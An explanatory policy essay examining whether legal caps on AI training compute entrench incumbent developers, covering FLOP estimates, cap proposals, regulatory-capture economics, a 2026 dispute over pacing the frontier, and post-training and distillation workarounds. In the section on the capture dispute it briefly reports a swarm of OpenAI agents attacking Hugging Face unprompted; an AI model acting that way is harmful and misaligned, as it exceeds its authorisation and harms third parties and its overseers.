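# Do Limits on AI Training Compute Entrench Existing Developers and Models?

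## What a training compute cap is and where today's models stand

A training compute cap is a legal ban on training any artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. The most detailed proposals date from 2025 and are meant to stop companies from building systems far more capable than people and then failing to control them. They would limit computation because governments can find and measure it. Software crosses borders at no cost, but training large models requires expensive, specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make.

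Critics object that a ban on new large training runs leaves existing large models, and the chips that trained them, in place and so protects the companies and states that own them. The strength of this entrenchment critique depends first on where the legal limit falls among existing models.

### How a training run works and how to count it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run sets these parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in trillions of tokens of text and code, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then adds skills and shapes behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks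 and a program adjusts the parameters based on the model's scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes post-training as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that the run uses. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

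training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters used.

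Anthropic, for example, has not published the size of its Claude Opus 4 models, so outsiders have to guess the numbers needed to calculate their training compute. In a thread in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each. That is 27 trillion tokens, and 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) comes to about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov had earlier guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, which gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, four times as much.

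An inspector would more likely calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed in actual use, and the running time in seconds. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 of them together perform 10^19 FLOP a second and finish the Opus-sized run in about twelve weeks. This method also works for post-training, where the formula is unreliable because the model spends much of its compute generating attempts for the scorer to judge.

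### Four rules that are easy to confuse

A training compute cap prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute, whereas a developer who crosses a reporting threshold may still train but must report the run, submit to an audit or get a licence. California's SB 53 sets such a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the American dispute of late 2026 is over another at 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the lower threshold as favouring established companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that well-funded laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small developers. He may well be right, but his argument is about fixed costs. A cap would harm an entrant (a developer still trying to build its first competitive model) differently, by prohibiting larger training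 runs however much money it has.

Some proposals also limit the rate of computation, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A rate limit restricts how fast a system may compute, rather than the total computation used to train it, so it can apply to a finished model in operation, which a limit on training cannot do.

Limits on chip stocks restrict who may hold chips, where they may keep them, or how many chips factories may make. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, includes such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is any set of chips with the computing power of one H100; sixteen H100s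 cost about $500,000 in 2025.) At 40% use, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's training cap, so an unmonitored owner could hardly exceed the cap. The 16-chip rule doesn't limit how many chips a company may own inside monitored facilities.

A newer idea is to limit a result of training rather than the compute used. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. Kaplan points out that this loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

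### The proposals and what they leave legal

The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and the difference follows from what each author wants to stop.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP. *How to not build AGI*, in Keep the Future Human, explains that he wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and chose a figure larger than any AI system had used at the time of writing. The cap counts all the compute that goes into a model's output, so it is somewhat broader than a limit on single training runs. He also proposes a rate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, at which a cluster would reach the cap in about four months. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit would not by itself prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it were quite low, so he relies on legal liability for that. The strictest liability would apply to systems that combine high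 capability, generality and autonomy. Rules would be milder for systems that lack one of these, such as a limited personal assistant, a self-driving car, or a powerful general system that answers questions but cannot act on its own.

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes the same cap under a different institution. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes it as a more centralised plan that would send all frontier development through a single international body. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, developers would need a licence for training runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, so they could still build large general models with permission.

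The lower caps would restrict training immediately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above a compute threshold that an expert panel would revise as methods improve. The pause is meant to prevent harms ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to permanent loss of human control, and it would exempt smaller training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list this proposal's cap as 10^25 FLOP, but the paper gives that number only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

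MIRI's draft is the strictest. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor runs above 10^22, and restrict research into better algorithms. People could keep using current AI. The treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It also allows supervised exceptions to the cap for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

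| Proposal | Date | Author | Cap (FLOP) | Reporting, licensing or monitoring from | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | Anthony Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | April 2025 | Andrea Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Compute Pause Button | September 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 (example figure) | No figure | Caps on chip production |
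| MIRI draft agreement | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities; caps on chip production |

### Where the models of 2026 stand

Two public statements about training compute from the end of 2026 seem to differ by at least a factor of ten. On 30 November, Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. He had been making the same case since October, when he asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that Anthropic's draft safety bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley"; 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less. His statement, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*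 (2026), included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes post-training.

Both men can be roughly right. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, which are likely to be the largest models, and Nesov's estimates allow about 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0. Sacks was speaking in round powers of ten about the industry's leaders. In July 2026, the largest run on record at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI also finds that the compute of frontier runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, runs would soon pass 10^27 after Grok 4, a 2025 model, but no public record shows a run that large. Growth may have slowed, or the laboratories, which usually keep these figures secret, may not have disclosed such a run.

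A FLOP count also depends on the number format used in training. Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, about twice as fast on older hardware and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Nesov. The same cluster running for the same time can therefore produce very different FLOP counts, with no matching gain in the model. Nesov's old estimate for Opus assumed 8-bit training, and his new one assumes 16-bit. A treaty that set a cap without specifying the number format would leave the limit uncertain by a factor of two to four.

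A cap also needs a rule for which computation counts toward a model. Epoch AI used the stock-market filings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai to separate spending on the final training run from total research and development spending, which is larger. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining older base models and release the results as new ones. Whoever sets a cap would have to decide whether the compute count restarts from zero for such models.

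McCandlish's statement is the better evidence for Claude, because he has access to the records and disclosed something his company had commercial reasons to hide. Although he was arguing that a 10^26 threshold misses capable models and that regulators should use 10^25, he also said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. His disclosure should lower confidence in outside estimates generally. Epoch AI, which identified Grok-3 of February 2025 as the first model above 10^26, projected in 2025 that around 30 models would pass that threshold by the start of 2027. That projection now looks high, at least for Anthropic's share.

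The largest models of 2026 probably used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and many very capable ones used less. A cap at 10^27 would outlaw no training run on the public record. Grok 4 used half that much. The cap would, however, block a pretraining run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, if Nesov is right in guessing that it will need about 1.5 × 10^27. A cap at 10^25 would rule out the Opus 4 models, which by Nesov's figure used seven times that much. A cap at 10^24 would rule out almost every commercially important model. Even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which are well behind the 2026 frontier, would exceed it. Scher and colleagues put them at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 respectively. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download their parameters. Grok 4 used 500 times what MIRI's draft would permit.

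### The critique as three claims

"Caps entrench incumbents" combines three claims that can be true or false independently. An incumbent here is a company or state that owns a frontier model or a large stock of chips on the day the cap takes effect.

One claim is that a company whose existing model used more training compute than the new law allows would keep a product that no entrant may lawfully build in the same way. The company could also keep improving that model, although MIRI's draft would limit any further post-training run to 10^23 FLOP. This claim is stronger when the cap is lower. Nearly every leading product on the market exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP, while no known model yet exceeds 10^27.

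The claim about owning chips does not depend on there being models above the cap. A cap limits the size of each training run but not how many runs a company may carry out. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% use, but only about three days on 100,000. The larger company can therefore try a hundred versions while the smaller one trains its first, and it can use the same chips to serve customers between runs. The claim depends on whether a hundred attempts at the same size yield a much better model than one, which is an empirical question.

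The claim about state power concerns whoever sets the cap, inspects the chips and grants exceptions. In MIRI's draft, that is an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. A training run above the cap needs a two-thirds vote, so with only two members, either could veto an exception requested by a third country. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does. They also expect the United States to lose its technological lead under the agreement, which counts against the idea that a cap simply serves whoever is ahead. The remaining, narrower objection is that two governments would hold lasting authority over what everyone else may train.

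## Why limits on production can profit the firms already there

A law that limits an industry's output can raise the profits of the companies already in it, even if that wasn't the law's purpose. Economists worked out how in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly by studying transport and pollution rules. The argument that compute caps entrench existing AI developers and models draws on that work, but an AI model differs from a factory in ways that change the result.

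### Closed markets and free quotas

For most of the twentieth century, economists saw regulation as a benevolent planner's way of correcting market failures. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, credit the Chicago economist George Stigler with ending that consensus. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each consumer loses too little from a bad rule to study it or organise against it, while a few producers have enough at stake to study the rule and organise to influence it.

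Stigler argued that established producers especially want protection from newcomers. A cash subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it, but a licence requirement keeps them out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. His idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

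In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists recommend taxing it. Their answer, as Yohe summarises it in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, was that polluters prefer limits and have the means to press politicians for them.

An invented example shows why polluters would. Suppose 100 identical factories each make 10 units a year. Each has fixed costs of 50 and variable costs of half the square of its output, which is also 50 at 10 units. The price is 10, so each factory takes in 100, spends 100 and makes no profit. The government then cuts production, and the pollution that goes with it, by a fifth. With only 800 units for sale, buyers bid the price up to 14.

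If the government allows each factory 8 units and bars new factories, each one takes in 112, spends 82 and makes a profit of 30. The factories get the result of a cartel, enforced by the state. If the government instead taxes each unit 6, each factory keeps 8 per unit and again chooses to make 8 units, because any further unit would cost more than 8 to make. But each now takes in only 64 after tax, still spends 82, and loses 18 a year until some factories close.

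| Policy | Price to buyers | Yearly profit of each factory | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Free quota of 8 units each, no new factories | 14 | 30 | 0 |
| Tax of 6 per unit | 14 | −18 | 4,800 |
| 800 permits sold at auction | 14 | −18 | 4,800 |

If the government auctioned the permits, factories would pay up to 6 for each, the gap between the price of 14 and the 8 that the last unit costs to make. The free quota is therefore a gift of eight permits worth 48, which accounts for the whole difference between earning 30 and losing 18. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, shows this more generally by comparing eight kinds of pollution policy, including taxes, permits and legal liability. He finds that a government can design all eight to be equally efficient, but they distribute gains and losses differently. The limit makes something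 scarce, and the government decides who collects the value of the scarcity. Giving permits free to existing producers, in proportion to their past output, is one form of grandfathering. The other is to exempt whatever already exists from the new rule.

Main and Baird (1976), in a comment also titled *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found an error in the part of Buchanan and Tullock's paper about two consumers who harm each other, but the error does not affect the argument about industry. Yohe added that economists' preference for taxes is not entirely well founded when the regulator faces uncertainty. So a government may have honest reasons to choose a quantity limit, even though polluters may profit from it.

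### Rivals' costs and old plants

A company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain how in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). Suppose a new standard adds $2 to the cost of each unit at the largest company and $6 at its smaller rivals. The rivals raise their prices and sell less. If the market price rises by $5, the largest company earns $3 more on every unit it sells, and it gains overall unless it loses too many sales. It doesn't have to endure a price war first. Lancieri and Zingales give the real example of Hewlett-Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

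Fixed costs also favor established firms. Suppose an AI safety law costs every developer it covers $10 million a year. In August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), so it would pay about 0.015% of its revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would pay 20%. Sacks bases his objection to reporting thresholds on this difference.

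Robert Stavins's "Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation" (2006) examines exemptions for old equipment. The American Clean Air Act held new power plants to strict emission limits and left most existing plants alone. There were fair reasons for this, since adding pollution controls to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one, and the owners had invested under the earlier rules. But Stavins argued that such laws make replacement expensive, so owners keep old, dirty plants running longer, while newcomers, who have no old plants, pay the full cost of the new standard.

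A cap that leaves existing models in service works the same way, and it may favour incumbents more than the pollution rules did. Old power plants were usually worse than the new ones the law discouraged, but an above-cap model (one trained before the cap with more compute than it now allows) may be better than any model that can still be trained legally.

### How often companies actually gain

Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick tested the theory on share prices in 1982. If a rule only costs an industry money, the industry's shares should fall when the rule becomes more likely. They studied federal limits on cotton dust in textile mills and a 1973 Supreme Court decision that left in place a ban on letting clean air deteriorate, which made new metal smelters harder to build. In both cases, they found that existing producers' shares rose. John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks re-examined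 the cotton dust rules in 1986 but did not confirm the gain for textile companies. The smelter case fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument more closely, because the decision obstructed new plants in particular.

Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 private American electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by roughly three years. They found no significant effect on total emissions. Their study supports Stavins on delayed replacement but does not cover whether the utilities made more money.

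Sam Peltzman, who studied under Stigler and extended his theory, sees a larger problem with it. In the collection edited by Lancieri and colleagues, he points out that industries often, and perhaps usually, resist new regulation. Affected companies fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once a regulator exists, though, the industry usually has a strong influence on what it does. Peltzman had already shown in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that the costs of using politics limit even the winning group's gains.

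His own experience came from serving in 1970 and 1971 on a White House committee that wanted to let truckers and railroads compete more freely. Truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep the existing controls. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that most of the 435 representatives had truckers and a union local in their districts, and the plan failed. Four years later, with inflation high and the railroads losing billions, Ford was president and asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months. Congress enacted the committee's whole agenda within five years, and transport prices fell. The episode shows established companies defending a barrier they had lived with for decades, though one participant's memory of a turbulent decade can't show how much of the fall in prices came from deregulation.

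Peltzman's account probably fits compute caps better than Stigler's original one. The people proposing hard caps, such as Aguirre and the MIRI researchers, work for nonprofits that own no frontier models. But if a legislature adopted their idea, developers would have strong reason to lobby over which number format to count in, whether further training of an old base model starts a new count, and who gets an exception.

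### A training cap restricts quality

The factories in the example profit because fewer units reach the market. A cap on single training runs creates no such shortage, because any number of entrants may train at the cap and sell their service side by side. What the cap makes scarce is quality beyond the reach of a permitted run. (If chips run short, service can become scarce too, but that is a matter of who holds the chips.)

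Suppose buyers value a year's use of an above-cap model at 100 and of a capped rival at 60, and either costs 10 to serve. Several companies sell capped models, and competition brings their price down to 10. A buyer who chooses one comes out 50 ahead. The sole owner of an above-cap model has to leave buyers at least that well off, so it can charge up to 50 and earn 40, exactly the gap in quality. More generally:

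highest price for the above-cap model = price of a capped model + difference in value to the buyer

The owner's profit therefore falls as capped models improve. If better methods raise the value of a capped model to 80, the above-cap owner can charge only 30 and earns 20. Larger models also usually need more computation for each answer, which raises the cost of serving them. If the above-cap model costs 25 to serve, its owner earns 25 at the original price of 50. Many buyers may also have work that both models do equally well, and these buyers have no reason to pay more than 10 for the above-cap model.

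The number of companies that own an above-cap model matters even more. If a second company has an equally good one and both charge 50, either can take the other's customers by charging 49. The other then cuts its price to 48, and the price falls towards 10. Buyers then keep a benefit of 90 each instead of 50, and most of the margin disappears. Some of it would probably survive in practice, because rival models are never identical, customers dislike switching, and a handful of companies that compete for years can learn not to undercut each other.

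A single company would therefore profit most from a cap just below its own model and above everyone else's. A much lower cap, such as MIRI's, would favour nearly every leading developer, because their models are already above it. Compute is also an imperfect guide to quality, as Anthropic's figures for 2026 show, so a company could own the only model above a cap and still be unable to charge more for better quality.

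### The capture dispute of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators get employee-like access to every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He also mentioned that the company's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. His promise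 that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" could be cited in support of those accusations.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the call within a day or so. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, also supported slowing down but rejected the conditions. In a post reproduced in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026), he told the companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or that their chosen evaluators had to police competitors who were nowhere near the frontier. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime.

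Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The government would require Anthropic's rivals to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. Karpf also thought the evaluators would fail. In his view, bank supervisors are effective because the state sends them and can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator invited by Anthropic would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Doescher (2026), a *Washington Examiner* columnist, made the commercial charge more bluntly in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that the company could not afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating.

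On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, a threshold Sacks thought too low. Developers could still train models above this threshold, but they would have duties, such as letting third-party evaluators assess their models and practices for catastrophic risk. Sacks allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.

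Safety advocates had the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws.

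These two lines of criticism don't fit together well. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, compliance would cost a start-up little, and the bill would be a poor way to raise rivals' costs. The bill could still serve large developers' interests in another way, because a law that makes models hard to block and stops states from suspending them protects every large developer from the government, whether or not it hurts entrants. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thought the blocking rule looked like a company putting its business interests first.

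Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft by saying that it put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino said that the harm threshold came directly from California law, that a court should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, and that the company would rewrite the section on state laws. The company's answer on the compute threshold came in December, when McCandlish argued that 10^26 would miss capable models.

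In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei had suggested in September that the frontier could be paced either by limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research or by blocking models that reach a set level of capability without matching safeguards. He now preferred the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Under that approach, a government agency could stop a training run, which Parekh describes as close to a licence to train.

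A licence of that kind resembles Stigler's airline board more than the October bill does, because officials would decide case by case who may enter. But it is not a compute cap, and none of the companies in this dispute asked for a fixed legal ceiling on training runs, so the episode is only indirect evidence about caps.

### What a company's support for a rule shows

Suppose an observer thinks a proposed rule is equally likely to be good or bad for the public. If a company backs every rule that would profit it, good or bad, its support for such a rule doesn't change those odds. Now suppose the rule would cost the company money, and the company backs 30% of good rules of this kind but only 5% of bad ones (these percentages are invented). Its support then raises the probability that the rule is good from one half to six in seven. So a company's support is useful evidence about a rule's merit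 when the rule would cost it money, while support for a profitable rule mostly shows who expects to profit.

By this test, the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It gave evaluators access before any law required it, and it has adopted a 14-day waiting period before using new frontier AI to improve later models. Both steps can slow the company while its rivals continue. McCandlish's disclosure probably had a commercial cost too. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies away from the frontier, which a company bent on raising rivals' costs would not do. The phrase about commercial advantage and the bill's limits on government power count against the company. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

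Proving that a firm backed a rule for selfish reasons wouldn't settle whether the rule is good. Hewlett-Packard's stricter controls could have both hurt its rivals and reduced pollution. Likewise, the people proposing compute caps have no models to protect, but a rule they write sincerely can still give a firm a margin of 40.

### Why an agreed slowdown raises antitrust questions

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can violate it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled. A safety motive isn't a reliable defence. An engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

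The pricing example shows why agreements to limit training worry antitrust lawyers. Two companies each have a model worth 100 to buyers, and each could spend 15 per customer on training to raise that value to 120. If both do, competition holds their prices at the cost of serving, so buyers get the whole improvement and neither company recovers its 15. If they agree to stay at 100, each saves the 15 and buyers lose an improvement worth 20. Both companies would want this deal even if AI were perfectly safe. If the next generation is dangerous, the same deal might also prevent a disaster, and an outsider can't tell the two cases apart by reading the agreement.

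Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow down alone, but doing so can be expensive. If one company stays at 100 while the other reaches 120, the leader can charge 20 more than the laggard and still keep the customers. Sacks anticipated this objection, arguing that unreliable models expose their makers to lawsuits and put customers off, so trading some power for reliability is good business. OpenAI's conduct offers some evidence for that. It stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it later disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But a short pause after a scandal costs much less than a years-long slowdown while rivals keep going.

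Amodei conceded in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would also cover deals like the one in the example. Joint lobbying is legally safer for the companies. The Supreme Court has protected it since 1961, when it ruled for railroads that had campaigned together for laws against truckers. Rival developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit that they could not lawfully agree on in private. If Congress enacted a compute cap, each company would be obeying a statute, and antitrust enforcers would have no agreement to prosecute, even if one owner still earned the 40.

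## What owners of large existing models can still do under a cap

The pricing example held the above-cap model's value at 100 while capped rivals improved, but a real owner would improve its model too. If the law caps only new pretraining, the owner can keep training the old model, let it reason for longer, connect it to better software, and use it to produce smaller models that comply with the cap. An entrant can do some of this just as cheaply, but it has to start from a weaker model or from someone else's.

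### Further training of an old base model

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, and for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning. A ban on new pretraining would probably not have stopped any of those releases. OpenAI was having trouble with pretraining at the time, so it may not have relied on these methods entirely by choice.

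The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has published the cost of one such training run. It pretrained its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model, which uses 42 billion parameters on each token, on 30 trillion tokens, using about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), reinforcement learning then cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6. The previous version had scored 19, so most of the improvement came before this run. One of the earlier stages was "mid-training" on records of AI agents at work, and lawmakers who wanted to cap only pretraining would have to decide whether that stage counts.

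The run's compute is hard to estimate. It took 30 steps of roughly 3 billion tokens each. At eight operations per parameter per token (two to generate the token and six to learn from it), that is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the pretraining compute. An estimate based on the price is much higher. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $2.6 million buys 1.3 million hours, which yield 2 to 9 × 10^23 FLOP at the 5–20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. The token count leaves out grading, discarded attempts and the extra work of handling very long texts, and the hourly price is a guess, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

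An entrant can run the same procedure on a smaller base model but will probably get weaker results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models of up to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning and found that larger models consistently did better with the same amount of reinforcement learning compute, although their advantage did not grow in proportion to their size.

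There is also a limit to how much the owner can gain from one training method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted this curve to runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours:

gain = greatest possible gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, using four times C_mid achieves 80% of the possible gain, and nine times achieves 90%. An entrant with enough chips can therefore get close to its own ceiling, leaving the owner with an advantage of only the difference between the two ceilings. New methods and new practice tasks can raise both ceilings.

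MiMo-V2.6-Pro is evidence that this difference can be small. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have permitted its pretraining, yet the finished model scores 71.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, against 74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 70 for Claude Fable 5. It is much further behind on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting security flaws, scoring 47.9 against 78.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected many more companies to produce frontier models if progress stopped depending on ever larger pretraining runs. Of these results, only the coding scores support that expectation so far.

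### Longer reasoning and better tools

A cap on training does not restrict inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Scher and colleagues concede that controlling inference would require more invasive measures than their draft contains.

Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer typically makes up for about 100 times less training compute. On that estimate, an entrant with a model trained on 10^25 FLOP could match a 10^27 FLOP model by using that much more compute per answer.

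Using longer reasoning to match a larger model makes each answer more expensive. Suppose the entrant's model normally costs one cent per answer and the owner's larger model costs ten cents. To match the owner, the entrant has to spend between $1 and $10 per answer. At a million answers a day, the owner pays $100,000 and the entrant at least $1 million. A company can spread the cost of training over more customers, but as Epoch AI points out, it pays for inference again with every answer. The entrant could still compete for a few valuable problems, such as a drug design or a proof, but hardly for ordinary office work. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast, which helps the entrant catch up with the owner's current level, though the owner can use longer reasoning too.

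Tools give the owner less of an advantage. A harness is the software that lets a model open files, run commands and read the results. Xiaomi tested an unmodified open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, in seven harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, and its scores ranged from 15.2 to 33.5. Changing the harness took no training compute. But an entrant can also write or download a harness, and Xiaomi published some of its own. After Xiaomi trained the model further, its scores in the same harnesses ranged only from 40.3 to 46.6, so a well-trained model seems to depend less on its harness.

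### Using the old model to train new ones

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Xiaomi used its MiMo models to write training examples in programming, office work, visual design and cybersecurity, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens of them. Training a model with 9 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The student's score rose from 32.0 to 44.6 on SWE-bench Pro and from 5.0 to 30.3 on AutomationBench, which tests office tasks across several programs. On the older SWE-bench Verified, it rose by only about one point.

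An owner could repeat this for every market it serves, for example by training a fast model for phones and another for programmers. Each would comply with a cap on single training runs. The students would also give the owner a fallback if a government later restricted or deleted the old model.

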